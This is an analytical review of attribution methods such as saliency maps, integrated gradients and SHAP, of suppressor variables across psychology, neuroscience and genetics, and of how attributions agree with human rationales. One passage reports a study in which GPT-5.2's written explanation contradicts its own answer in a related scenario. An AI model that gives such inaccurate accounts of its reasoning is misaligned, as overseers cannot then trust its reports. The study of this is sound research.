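Researchers had suspected earlier that heat maps mainly show what stands out in a picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector. To test whether the maps depended on the model, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the resulting maps with the originals.

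Guided BackProp's maps hardly changed. The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which works on the network's last convolutional layer, changed a lot. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original ones.

They also showed how a network with random weights can produce a map with visible edges. In a very simple convolutional network, each small filter is either on or off, depending on the pixels it covers, and the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding filters are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the gradient changes there too and the edge shows up on the map.

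In *A Note about*, a reply to a related paper by Adebayo and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity between the scores of trained and random networks to two choices in the analysis: ignoring the signs of the scores, and including pixels whose score is zero only because they match the baseline. Once they corrected for both, the integrated-gradients scores of the two networks were uncorrelated.

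*Feature salience* also ignores the signs of the scores, which help distinguish suppression from a shortcut. Integrated-gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for the baseline. If a model cancels a watermark perfectly, its output is the same with and without the watermark, so the signed scores have the same total, however brightly the watermark shows on the map. If the model uses the watermark as a clue, the totals differ. Adding up absolute values hides this difference. Anyone who has both versions of a picture can also compare the outputs directly, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by cutting out the watermark.

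Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different objection. If a picture contains a single object, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, so the similarity proves nothing about the method. They therefore used pictures containing a handwritten digit and sometimes a simple shape. They trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99 percent accuracy. In the example maps, gradients and Guided BackProp highlighted whichever object the model was trained to identify. Yona and Greenfeld got similar results with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label.

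This is evidence against pure salience, because both objects stand out and the maps still follow the task. But the evidence is mostly example pictures, and neither method multiplies by the input.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several developers of layer-wise relevance propagation, questioned the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that maps of pure noise score extremely well on it, because noise never resembles the original map. They also pointed out that if a network's lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, randomising the layers above cannot make that patch matter, so an accurate map should stay partly the same. In their comparison, Guided BackProp and several variants of relevance propagation did much better than gradients at finding regions whose removal changed the prediction.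 But that was a removal test, so it can't settle whether suppressors deserve credit.

### Models that ignore a tag, and other kinds of network

A separate group, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), had already run part of the watermark experiment in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag to X-rays and to pictures of dogs, then checked each model's reliance on the tag by adding it to pictures from other classes. They counted a model as reliant if the tag switched more than 85 percent of its predictions to the tag's class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10 percent.

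They then measured how closely the attribution maps of tagged pictures resembled an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the dog task, integrated gradients scored 0.79 for the reliant model and 0.77 for the normal one. In a task that estimated age from hand X-rays, the scores were 0.67 and 0.46, so those maps did carry some information about reliance. If the normal models were trained on pictures without tags, as the design suggests, nothing in their training would have taught them to cancel the tags, and the attribution to the tags must have a cause other than suppression.

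This check has the advantage of testing the model's behaviour separately from the map. It is not conclusive, because a tag can shift a model's output without changing its answer.

Two other papers are relevant to whether attributions can still expose shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares the explanations of models with and without a spurious signal, and argues that some methods may reveal such signals even when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to regions of specific training images. They report finding shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attributions had missed.

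As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the watermark study or a reply to it. It is also unclear whether the study's results hold for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers. They found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. For one transformer design, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the attribution maps change considerably when the weights are randomised, unlike the output of an edge detector. Binder and colleagues' objection applies to that test too.

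The kind of image also affects how well a method works. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) found that on brain scans relevance propagation highlighted false structures and Grad-CAM missed the right places, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did consistently well. The paper's explanation is that the failing methods were tuned to natural photographs. None of these newer comparisons varied whether a feature was a clue, a nuisance or new, so they cannot show how much of the misattribution comes from suppression.

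## How often suppression appears in real data

Benchmarks with planted suppressors do not show how common suppressors are in real data. Almost all existing counts come from psychology and political science, where researchers fit regressions with a few features. Most of these counts use a much broader definition than Horst's, so readers can easily mistake them for rates of classical suppression.

### What the broad definition includes

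Recent work often uses a broad definition like Conger's. For example, *Three Approaches to Testing for Statistical Suppression* (Muniz and MacKinnon, 2025) describes suppression as an unexpected increase in an effect after adjusting for a third variable. Some researchers also count cases where a feature's weight changes sign. Under both definitions, the suppressor may be closely related to the target.

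*Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) uses birth weight as an example. People who were heavier at birth tend to have slightly lower blood pressure as adults. But heavier babies also tend to become heavier adults, and heavier adults tend to have higher blood pressure. The link between high birth weight and low blood pressure gets stronger when we compare only people of the same adult weight, which makes adult weight a suppressor in the broad sense. Doctors would still consider adult weight relevant to blood pressure, so an attribution that gave it credit would agree with their judgment.

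Allison (2022), in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, explains the arithmetic with a rule for two features rescaled to the same spread:

correlation of x₁ with the target = weight of x₁ + (correlation between x₁ and x₂) × weight of x₂

If the two terms on the right have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and the correlation understates the weight of x₁ or has the opposite sign. This can happen even when all three correlations are positive. If the features have correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 with the target and 0.60 with each other, their weights are 0.44 and −0.06. Allison, who teaches courses on regression, had at first told a correspondent that this was impossible. Allison concludes that suppression may be more common than analysts expect. It is likely when two features are strongly correlated but differ greatly in their correlation with the target.

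In classical suppression, the extreme case, the benefit depends only on r, the correlation between the two features. Adding the suppressor multiplies the explained variance by 1/(1 − r²). With r = 0.3, the model explains 10 percent more variance than before. With r = 0.6, as in Nickerson and Brown's example, it explains 56 percent more, and with r = 0.9 more than five times as much. (The explained variance can't exceed 100 percent, so a gain this large is possible only if the first feature explains little by itself.)

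### Scores from before and after treatment

*Contextualizing Statistical Suppression Within Pretest-Posttest Designs* (Farmus, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) gives the most direct count of how often suppression appears. It covers studies that measured the same thing twice, often before and after a treatment, and predicted the later score from the earlier one and one other feature. Because the models had only these two features, any increase in the other feature's weight had to come from including the earlier score.

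Farmus and colleagues searched more than 1,000 psychology articles and found 80 that used this design and reported the necessary numbers. In 14 of the 80, the earlier score acted as a suppressor in the broad sense. Those 14 articles contained 18 cases, and in seven the other feature's association with the later score changed by at least 0.10.

They then fitted 925 such models to data from a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for autistic children, in which 58 children and their parents took part. Suppression appeared in 208 models, or 22.5 percent. In 50 of these, about 5 percent of all the models, the weight exceeded the correlation by at least 0.10.

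Chance alone would produce many of the cases behind these rates of around 20 percent, because Farmus and colleagues counted any increase or change of sign, however small. The earlier score nearly always has a positive weight, because people who score high before treatment tend to score high afterwards. By Allison's rule, a model then counts as suppression whenever the other feature's weight and that feature's correlation with the earlier score have opposite signs. For a feature unrelated to either score, the two signs are independent coin flips, so about half of the models with such features would count.

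The observed rate is therefore lower than useless features would have produced, so a rate of 20 percent is not evidence that 20 percent of the features remove noise. The lower rate makes sense because real features often overlap with the earlier score and lose weight when that score is added to the model. The stricter threshold of 0.10 helps only a little, because with 58 families the correlation between two unrelated measurements has a standard error of about 0.13.

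Farmus and colleagues found no classical suppression among the cases they could classify. They could not have found any in the therapy data, because they considered only the earlier score as a possible suppressor, and its correlation with the later score was always at least 0.36. Their examples suggest that the other feature sometimes fits the classical definition better. Children's verbal reasoning had a correlation of only 0.04 with their later emotion regulation. When the model also included earlier emotion regulation, verbal reasoning had a weight of 0.19 and added about 3 percentage points to the explained variance. But this is only a candidate for classical suppression, because with so few children the true correlation could easily be 0.2 or −0.2.

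Farmus and colleagues also suggest a possible source of the noise. A parent in a bad mood may rate a child more harshly on every questionnaire completed that day. That mood then affects both the earlier score and the other feature, but it has little to do with how the child is doing ten weeks later. Including the earlier score removes some of this noise from the other feature. In support of this, the increases tended to be larger when the earlier score was less closely correlated with the later one.

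Other methodologists would call some of these increases artefacts. If the earlier score contains measurement error and is correlated with the other feature, controlling for that score can exaggerate the feature's effect. Farmus and colleagues argue that some associations dismissed as spurious are suppression. The distinction matters less for prediction, because a weight that improves predictions on new data is useful whatever its causal interpretation, but Farmus and colleagues did not test their models on new data.

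### Published results that depend on control variables

In *Achieving Statistical Significance with Control Variables and Without Transparency*, Lenz and Sahn (2020) reanalysed observational studies from a leading journal to find out how often a study's main finding depends on suppression in the broad sense. In over 30 percent of the articles, the key result was statistically significant only because control variables had increased the estimated effect. None of these articles disclosed or justified this.

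This figure reflects how researchers choose and report their models more than how often suppression occurs in data. Researchers decide which controls to include, and significant results are easier to publish. If they try several sets of controls and report the one that gives a significant result, suppression will be more common in published models than in a random selection of possible ones. The count also includes controls that are themselves good predictors of the outcome.

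A significance threshold can also exaggerate a small change. *Latent Profile Analysis of Distinct Patterns of Treatment and Assessment Practices*, a study of youth mental health providers, reports three cases in which a feature distinguished between two groups of providers only in a model with other features. The study attributes this to suppression, and many of its features were strongly correlated. But a result can also become significant after a tiny change in the estimate, or because the added features explain some of the remaining variation. In logistic regression, which predicts categories, a coefficient can grow when the added feature predicts the target well but is unrelated to the first feature.

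### Scales designed to detect flattering answers

Psychologists have also built features intended to work as suppressors. People who fill in a personality questionnaire may describe themselves too favourably, which adds noise to their scores. Many questionnaires therefore include a response-bias scale, such as a list of implausibly virtuous behaviours. Someone who claims nearly all of them is probably exaggerating elsewhere too. If the scale measured only the tendency to exaggerate, it could correct the other scores without predicting the outcome itself.

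McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues (2010) reviewed the research on whether response bias scales work in *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance*. They looked for suppression and for moderation, in which a questionnaire predicts better for people with some levels of bias than for others. They found only 41 studies, although psychologists had been discussing response bias for about a century. There was enough evidence to conclude that support for the scales was weak in personality assessment and workplace research, but too few studies to judge the scales for emotional disorders, disability claims and forensic settings.

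McGrath and colleagues say that weak support could mean that there was little bias to remove or that the scales did not measure it well. In *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, Morey objects that the available research does show moderation, and that considerable evidence supports the scales in the Personality Assessment Inventory. Morey developed that questionnaire and so is not a neutral judge of it. The objection is also mainly about moderation, so it does little to strengthen the weak evidence for suppression.

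Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Does Response Distortion Statistically Affect the Relations Between Self-Report Psychopathy Measures*, ran a much larger test on a single sample of 1,661 offenders in prison or court-ordered drug treatment. Psychopathy seems a good place to look for biased answers, since lying is one of its features. The researchers ran 378 tests of suppression, checking whether each of six bias scales improved the relation between each of seven questionnaire scores for psychopathy and each of nine outcomes, including interview ratings and prison infractions.

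Of the 378 tests, 65 (17.2 percent) showed significant suppression, compared with 2.5 percent in simulations where the bias scales had no relation to the outcomes. But the effects were small, and the 65 results are not independent because all the tests used the same people and overlapping questionnaires. Controlling for the bias scale significantly weakened the relation in another 128 tests, nearly twice as many as showed suppression.

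The results suggest that even the significant cases weren't mainly due to dishonest answers. The psychopathy score for impulsive and antisocial tendencies had correlations of −0.38 to −0.58 with the three scales for flattering answers. If the shared part had been noise, the strongest of these correlations would have let the model explain about 50 percent more variance, yet only 2 of the 54 tests for this score showed suppression. The score for "fearless dominance", which measures boldness and resistance to stress, had weaker correlations with the same scales (0.16 to 0.31), but 25 of its 54 tests showed suppression.

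Watts and colleagues explain this by noting that people who score high on the bias scales tend to be emotionally stable, and that fearless dominance also includes a good deal of stability. Removing this healthy part leaves a score more closely related to antisocial behaviour. They found similar increases when they controlled for ordinary personality traits instead. So the bias scales did act as suppressors, but they probably suppressed a real trait that this outcome did not depend on.

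The participants also had little reason to lie, because their answers were confidential and did not affect their parole or treatment. A bias scale might be more useful in a custody dispute or a parole hearing. The same feature can therefore be a useful suppressor in one setting and useless in another, depending on how much noise there is to remove.

### Whether suppression replicates

Psychologists have consistently found suppressor effects in two sets of data, although critics often say that such effects rarely replicate and mean little when they do. In studies of guilt and shame, people who feel more guilt tend to be less aggressive and people who feel more shame tend to be more aggressive, but people who feel more of one emotion usually feel more of the other. Including both emotions in a regression strengthens guilt's negative association with aggression and shame's positive one. Self-esteem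 and narcissism show the same pattern when the outcome is antisocial behaviour.

Costello and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors*, report another such pair. They compared social and economic conservatism as predictors of outcomes such as authoritarianism and cognitive rigidity in three community samples totaling 1,487 people. Across the samples, controlling for either kind increased the other's relation to these outcomes.

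These examples answer the general criticism, but they all involve mutual suppression (also called reciprocal suppression), so they don't show that classical suppressors replicate equally well. They also wouldn't cause the kind of disagreement that a classical suppressor causes, since few people would call shame irrelevant to aggression. The size of each feature's attribution might still surprise someone.

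Classical suppression may fail to replicate because the studies are too small. Suppose a questionnaire correlates at 0.3 with the outcome, and a classical suppressor correlates at 0.3 with the questionnaire. Adding the suppressor raises the explained variance from 9.0 to 9.9 percent. A study would need about 800 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual significance level. With Nickerson and Brown's correlations of 0.44 and 0.60, just over 50 would be enough. Most of the evidence on questionnaires involves correlations closer to the weaker example, so we should often expect replications to fail even if the suppressor is real.

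### Brain recordings

Strong suppression is more likely to appear in electrical recordings of the brain. Dozens of sensors record the same eye movements, muscle activity and background rhythms, which are often much stronger than the activity of interest. Many other sensors can therefore help to remove the noise from any one sensor.

In Haufe and colleagues' recording from the parked car, the activation patterns looked like single brain sources and the weights did not, which fits this expectation. Isolating one source required cancelling others, and a predictive model would use the same arithmetic. But the analysis extracted rhythms and did not predict a target, so it can't show which sensors were informative about one.

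Even for a model that does predict a target, the difference between weights and patterns does not measure how many features are suppressors, as the VGG-16 experiment showed. Highly correlated sensors also make the weights unstable. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each weight is about seven times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A sensor can then get a large weight by chance, and that weight may change in a second recording session.

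To count classical suppressors, a researcher would have to measure each sensor's own association with the target and how much the sensor improves prediction on new data when added to the others. It is hard to establish that a sensor has no association with the target. The skull and scalp spread the activity of a single source over much of the head, so even a distant sensor may pick up a little of the signal. Strictly classical suppressors could therefore be rare in such recordings, while sensors that nearly meet the definition are common.

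The count also depends on how many sensors the model uses to remove the noise. Suppose the target is +1 or −1. One sensor records the target plus a disturbance with a variance of 1, and the other sensors record only the disturbance. Each sensor also adds its own noise, with a variance of 0.25. Fitting the best linear model gives the following results.

| Sensors that record only the disturbance | Weight of each, if the informative sensor has a weight of 1 | Error rate | Rise in error rate if we drop one and refit |
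|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18.6% | – |
| 1 | −0.80 | 6.8% | 11.8 points |
| 10 | −0.10 | 2.8% | 0.06 points |

In the last row, ten of the eleven features are classical suppressors. Together they prevent most of the errors, and their combined weight is nearly as large in magnitude as the informative sensor's. But removing any one of them has little effect, because the other nine can compensate. A survey that counted features with a nonzero weight would report a rate of 91 percent, whereas one that removed features one at a time and counted only those whose removal caused a noticeable loss would report almost none.

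### Reference genes

Some laboratories add classical suppressors on purpose. Quantitative PCR, a common test of gene activity, copies genetic material in cycles, roughly doubling it each cycle. The result is the number of cycles needed to reach a fixed amount. A gene that is four times as active should reach that amount two cycles earlier. But the result also depends on how much material was in the tube, and a tube with a quarter of the usual amount takes two cycles longer.

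The laboratory therefore also measures a reference gene, which it chooses because its activity should be the same in healthy and sick people. Subtracting the reference gene's cycles from those of the gene of interest removes the effect of the amount of material. In this made-up example, the disease makes the gene of interest four times as active:

| Sample | Cycles for the gene of interest | Cycles for the reference gene | Difference |
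|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person, usual amount | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Patient, usual amount | 23 | 20 | 3 |
| Patient, a quarter of the usual amount | 25 | 22 | 3 |

Without the reference gene, the patient in the last row looks healthy. A model trained on both measurements would give them weights of equal size and opposite sign, as in the simplest two-feature example. If the reference gene were associated with the disease, subtracting it would remove part of the signal, so the laboratory deliberately looks for a gene that is not associated with the disease.

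Such genes are part of tests in regular medical use. Oncotype DX, which estimates the risk that a breast cancer will return, measures 21 genes, five of which are reference genes. In a model trained on the 21 raw measurements, the reference genes could get substantial SHAP scores. A biologist might then treat them as leads for cancer research, although the test's developers chose them because their expression is stable.

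Physicists use the same technique in gravitational-wave detectors. Extra sensors record disturbances such as ground vibrations and electrical interference, and software subtracts their effect from the main signal. A passing gravitational wave would have no noticeable effect on these sensors.

These examples show that strong classical suppressors exist outside simulations, but they can't be used to estimate how common suppressors are, because engineers add them where they already know noise is a problem. Engineers also often subtract the reference measurement before training a model, so the reference gene, for example, is no longer one of the model's features, as with partial regression. Good data preparation can therefore make suppressors less common in models even though removing noise matters just as much.

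### Why the rates do not carry over to images and text

Even a reliable rate from small regressions would be a poor guide to image or text models, partly because of how researchers choose features. According to Pandey and Elliott, social work researchers often test each feature's relation to the outcome separately and drop those that show none. This removes classical suppressors before the regression is run, so surveys of published models will miss them. An image classifier usually receives every pixel, including those that such a test would have excluded.

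Suppression also has more opportunities to occur when there are more features. A suppressor in a two-feature regression can share noise with only one other feature, whereas one in an image with thousands of pixels can share it with any of many informative pixels or a combination of them. If noise is correlated across the whole image, nearly every uninformative pixel could have a nonzero weight in the best linear model. It is then more useful to measure how large these weights are and how much worse the predictions would be without them than to count the suppressors.

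Correlations between features can also be far stronger in images than in questionnaires. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, a classical suppressor could multiply the explained variance by 50, as long as the informative feature alone explained less than 2 percent. Neighbouring pixels are that closely correlated in the blurred benchmark images, and often in photographs too. But two neighbouring pixels on a horse both carry information about the horse as well as the lighting, so they are mostly redundant. Only pixels outside the object could be classical suppressors.

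The definition of a suppressor is hard to apply to photographs. In a survey of regressions, researchers can check whether blood pressure or verbal ability is related to the target, because each feature means the same thing for every person. A pixel shows different things in different pictures, so its association with the label across the collection reveals little about its role in any one picture. Researchers could instead count larger features such as "background" or "lighting", but the rate of suppression would then depend on how they divided up the image.

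Text poses a similar problem. Document length could be a suppressor for a model that counts words, because three uses of "excellent" mean more in a short review than in a long one, even if length is unrelated to the verdict. But a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of "good", so it resembles a switch in the exclusive-or example more than a measurement of noise. A count of words that matter only in combination with others would mix these two effects.

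Suppression is most likely to matter when an informative feature contains a lot of noise and other features record that noise with little or none of the signal. The noise must also behave the same way in new data, and the model needs enough examples to learn the correction. Laboratory measurements that depend on the patient's age or meals can meet these conditions, as can recordings from many sensors. Confidential questionnaires often have too little shared noise to remove. In images, the importance of suppression probably varies with the task. Correcting for the scanner and the surrounding anatomy can help a model detect a faint change in tissue more than similar corrections can help it recognise a horse in full daylight.

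## Studies comparing attributions with human judgment

If models often use suppressors, their attributions should disagree with human rationales as a result. Studies that compare the two usually find that agreement is far from perfect. But these studies report only total disagreement, and suppression is one of several possible contributors.

### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose a person marks four words in a post as the reason for calling it hateful, and an attribution method gives its four highest scores to three of those words and one other. The two selections share three words out of five in total, so their intersection over union is 0.6. Token F1 combines the share of the method's top four words that the person marked with the share of the person's marked words that are in the method's top four. Both shares are three quarters here, so the F1 is 0.75.

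Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, also use a score called IoU-F1, which counts a match only if the overlap reaches a threshold such as 50 percent. If the person and the method had agreed on two words instead of three, the overlap would be 2 out of 6, which would not count as a match at that threshold. All these measures need a cutoff between highlighted and other words, except AUPRC, which tests how well the method's scores rank the words the person marked above the unmarked ones.

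For images, researchers measure how much the heat map overlaps the region that an expert drew, or check only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside that region. The two methods can give opposite results. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a heat map for fluid around the lung that has an overlap of only 0.078 with the radiologists' outline but counts as a hit because its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline.

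A suppressor can lower any of these scores, as when breakfast outranks the glucose reading that a doctor would mark.

### Chest X-rays

Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on X-rays with ten kinds of finding, including enlarged hearts, collapsed lungs and support devices such as tubes and wires. Two radiologists outlined the findings. A separate group of radiologists then drew their own outlines, which showed how well the two groups agreed.

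Grad-CAM, applied to the DenseNet121 network, generally did best. In the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap with the first group of radiologists' outlines was on average 26.6 percent lower than the second group's overlap with them, and its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76 percent lower.

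Much of this gap may come from the coarse grid that Grad-CAM uses for its maps. The model detected support devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the overlap for them was only 0.163. A map that covered a tube completely but was five times as wide would have an overlap of only 0.2.

For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56 percent higher than that of the second group of radiologists. Experts evidently draw the borders of this finding quite differently from one another.

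Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether a poor match between attributions and human judgment is due to the model or to the attribution method. If suppression caused the mismatch, both would be working correctly.

### Language tasks

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, asked whether explanations that describe a model accurately can agree with expert judgment. They applied six explanation methods to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks: judging film reviews, recognising what a user wants and sorting newsgroup posts by topic. GPT-4 ranked the words by importance in place of human experts. On a sample of the short texts, its rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.86 with those of one language researcher.

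For reviews and user requests, Shapley values and LIME shared over 60 percent of their top four words with GPT-4, although the full rankings were only weakly correlated. Lu and Ma conclude that attributions can be both faithful and plausible. But the texts averaged only about seven to nine words, so two random selections of four words from the same text would already share roughly half.

Their removal tests are more informative. On newsgroup posts, removing the words that GPT-4 rated as important lowered BERT's confidence in its answer by 58 percentage points, compared with 22 points for integrated gradients and 89 for Shapley values. GPT-4 thus identified influential words better than integrated gradients did, even though it had no access to BERT's workings. When integrated gradients disagree with a person on this task, the method itself may well be at fault.

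Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models to detect hate speech in English posts and Portuguese comments. They compared the models' attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each word, with human rationales, the words that people had marked. The table shows two of their models for the English posts. The first learned to predict hidden parts of the rationales before it learned to classify posts. The second learned to classify posts while learning to match its attention to the rationales.

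| Training | Accuracy | AUPRC | Token F1 | IoU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict rationales, then classify | 70.4% | 0.745 | 0.504 | 0.141 |
| Match attention while classifying | 69.6% | 0.753 | 0.651 | 0.539 |

The two models are almost equally accurate and rank the marked words almost equally well, but the second model's IoU-F1 is nearly four times the first's. The first model spreads its attention over more words, so the cutoff probably selects the wrong number of them. A low agreement score can therefore result as much from the cutoff as from a difference over which words matter.

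Both models are small by 2026 standards, but Muscato and colleagues chose this type to allow comparison with earlier work. Studies of newer language models often examine explanations that the model writes itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether such explanations help predict the model's answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving, but its answer in a related scenario contradicted this principle. The paper distinguishes explanations that cite a feature that had no influence on the answer from those that omit an influential one. It compares explanations with the model's behaviour, not with human rationales.

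### What can cause a disagreement

An attribution method may give a wrong picture of what the model relies on. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested this on chest X-rays by revealing the highest-scoring parts of each image first and tracking the model's prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and two related methods scored about 0.49, all below the 0.683 for a random order, although their maps looked more focused than the others. This is weak evidence against the maps, because scattered random pixels may roughly show the whole X-ray. The randomisation test described earlier is stronger evidence, since Guided BackProp's maps hardly changed when the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones.

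An attribution can also be correct about a pixel's effect on a score when that effect doesn't change the decision. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits. At first, the pixel with the highest attribution was always inside the box around the digit. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51 percent, but the pixel with the highest attribution was now never inside the box. The corner pixel looks like a suppressor because it is irrelevant to people and important to an accurate model, but it doesn't cancel any noise. An attribution of the difference between two digits' scores would give it zero.

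Shortcuts are the best-documented cause of such disagreement, through experiments such as one that pasted the source tag from a horse picture onto a picture of a Ferrari. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) planted misleading backgrounds in pictures of dogs and birds. The attribution methods highlighted the backgrounds, but people who saw the maps were unsure whether the model was reliable and did not reject it outright. So people may not reach the right conclusion even when the disagreement is visible.

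Models can also use real signals that people don't know about. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina and high blood sugar from a photograph of the outer eye. Doctors are not trained to do either task. One possible new sign of high blood sugar was a paler eyelid margin. The researchers suggest that diabetes may affect the oil glands there, but they did not test this.

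Human rationales are often incomplete or inconsistent. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for rationales in the English hate speech data and 0.62 in the Portuguese data. If annotators agree only moderately, no attribution can agree closely with all of them. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports 0.84 for film reviews, but its annotators checked rationales proposed by a language model, which probably made them agree more.

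Even a small difference in where a passage begins or ends can count as a disagreement. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) examined three models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes. Whole passages almost never matched at any cutoff, although individual words did.

Interactions between features cause disagreements because a list of separate scores can't show how features combine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) evaluated explanations that name pairs of phrases, on the task of deciding how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The best agreement with human annotations was 78 percent for single words but only 57 percent for the pairs. Most of that gap could arise because both halves of a pair have to match. If each half matched 78 percent of the time, independently of the other,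 both would match only 61 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because the scores are average precisions, but it suggests that the gap is weak evidence that people and models combine words differently.

The best evidence on suppression is still the experiment with increasingly correlated background noise in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. None of the comparisons with human rationales described here tested whether a feature that people had not marked was cancelling noise.

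### Two attempts to explain what a model uses

Lang and colleagues came closest to sorting unexpected features by cause. For eight prediction tasks, they used an image generator to find visual attributes that changed a classifier's prediction. They asked a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists to explain these attributes. The panel recognised some as known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. It explained others as the result of confounding. For example, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, probably because both are more common in women of reproductive age. The panel thought a few attributes, such as a pale eyelid margin, might be new discoveries.

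Noise cancelling might explain one of the paper's puzzling results, although the paper has no category for it. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, and average blood sugar also tends to rise, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. The panel suspected this was because the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain are healthier than usual.

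But if age also changes another part of the eye in a way that resembles an effect of high blood sugar, the model could use the ring to correct for age. The panel's explanation implies that people in this data set with a thicker ring have lower blood sugar, while classical suppression implies that the two are unrelated. Someone with the photographs and the laboratory results could check which is true.

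DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five skin cancer classifiers. For each classifier, they generated pairs of similar images, one classified as benign and the other as malignant, and two dermatologists independently noted the differences. Darker pigmentation of the mole was the most frequent difference for every classifier. The texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image also influenced classifiers, which the researchers call potentially undesirable.

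Some of these features might be suppressors. For example, a model could use the surrounding skin to judge whether a mole is unusually dark for that patient. Colour balance is a weaker candidate if the tint affects the whole picture, because a model that corrected for the tint perfectly would give the same output whatever the tint.

These studies can't provide rates even for the causes they consider. DeGrave and colleagues point out that an attribute's frequency depends partly on the image generator and on what dermatologists notice. Lang and colleagues discarded attributes that raised some predictions and lowered others, which would exclude many features whose effects depend on other features.

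### How often suppression is the cause

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that sorts a sample of disagreements by cause and includes suppression as a category, so the share due to suppression is unknown. The survey rates from psychology can't serve as an estimate, because they mostly cover a broader kind of suppression in regressions with few features.

Suppression must cause some disagreements between attributions and human judgment, since laboratory tests with reference genes contain strong suppressors that a biologist could mistake for disease genes. But it can't cause all of them, because attribution methods also highlighted watermarks and tags in models whose predictions would not have improved by cancelling them, and annotators disagree with one another even when no model is involved.

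Suppression probably explains only a small part of the disagreement in the chest X-ray and hate speech comparisons, where coarse maps, cutoffs and inconsistent human marks can account for much of it. Suppression could explain much more in models of laboratory values or recordings from many sensors, where there is often more noise to cancel. These judgments are based on how suppression works, and a direct measurement could overturn them.

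An upper limit on the share of disagreements due to classical suppression would be easier to find than the exact share. Researchers could collect the features that got a high attribution score but that people didn't mark, and count how many have no marginal association with the target. This count would give the upper limit, but the true share could be much lower, because the count would also include features that matter only in combination and features that the attribution method credited by mistake.

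### Tests that would identify a suppressor

To measure the share itself, researchers could apply five tests to each of these features:

1. Change the feature's recorded value and leave the other features alone. If the output doesn't change, the attribution method has probably misreported the model.
2. Test whether the feature has a marginal association with the target.
3. Test whether it has a conditional association with the target, given the other features.
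4. Retrain the model without the feature and compare the error on new data.
5. Check whether the original model's output is correlated with the feature.

The table applies these five tests to three made-up cases, and a sixth row adds a comparison that the tests leave out. The suppressor is x₂ in the two-feature Gaussian problem. The shortcut is a tag that appears on 80 percent of horse pictures and 20 percent of other pictures, in a model that also has one genuine feature as noisy as x₁. The interaction partner is one of the two hallway light switches. In each case, the two answers are equally common, so guessing gives a 50 percent error rate.

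| Test | Suppressor | Shortcut | Interaction partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after shuffling the feature | Rises from 3.1% to 19.1% | Rises from 9.5% to 17.5% | Rises from 0% to 50% |
| Error when predicting from the feature alone | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Conditional association | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error after retraining without the feature | Rises from 3.1% to 13.2% | Rises from 9.5% to 13.2% | Rises from 0% to 50% |
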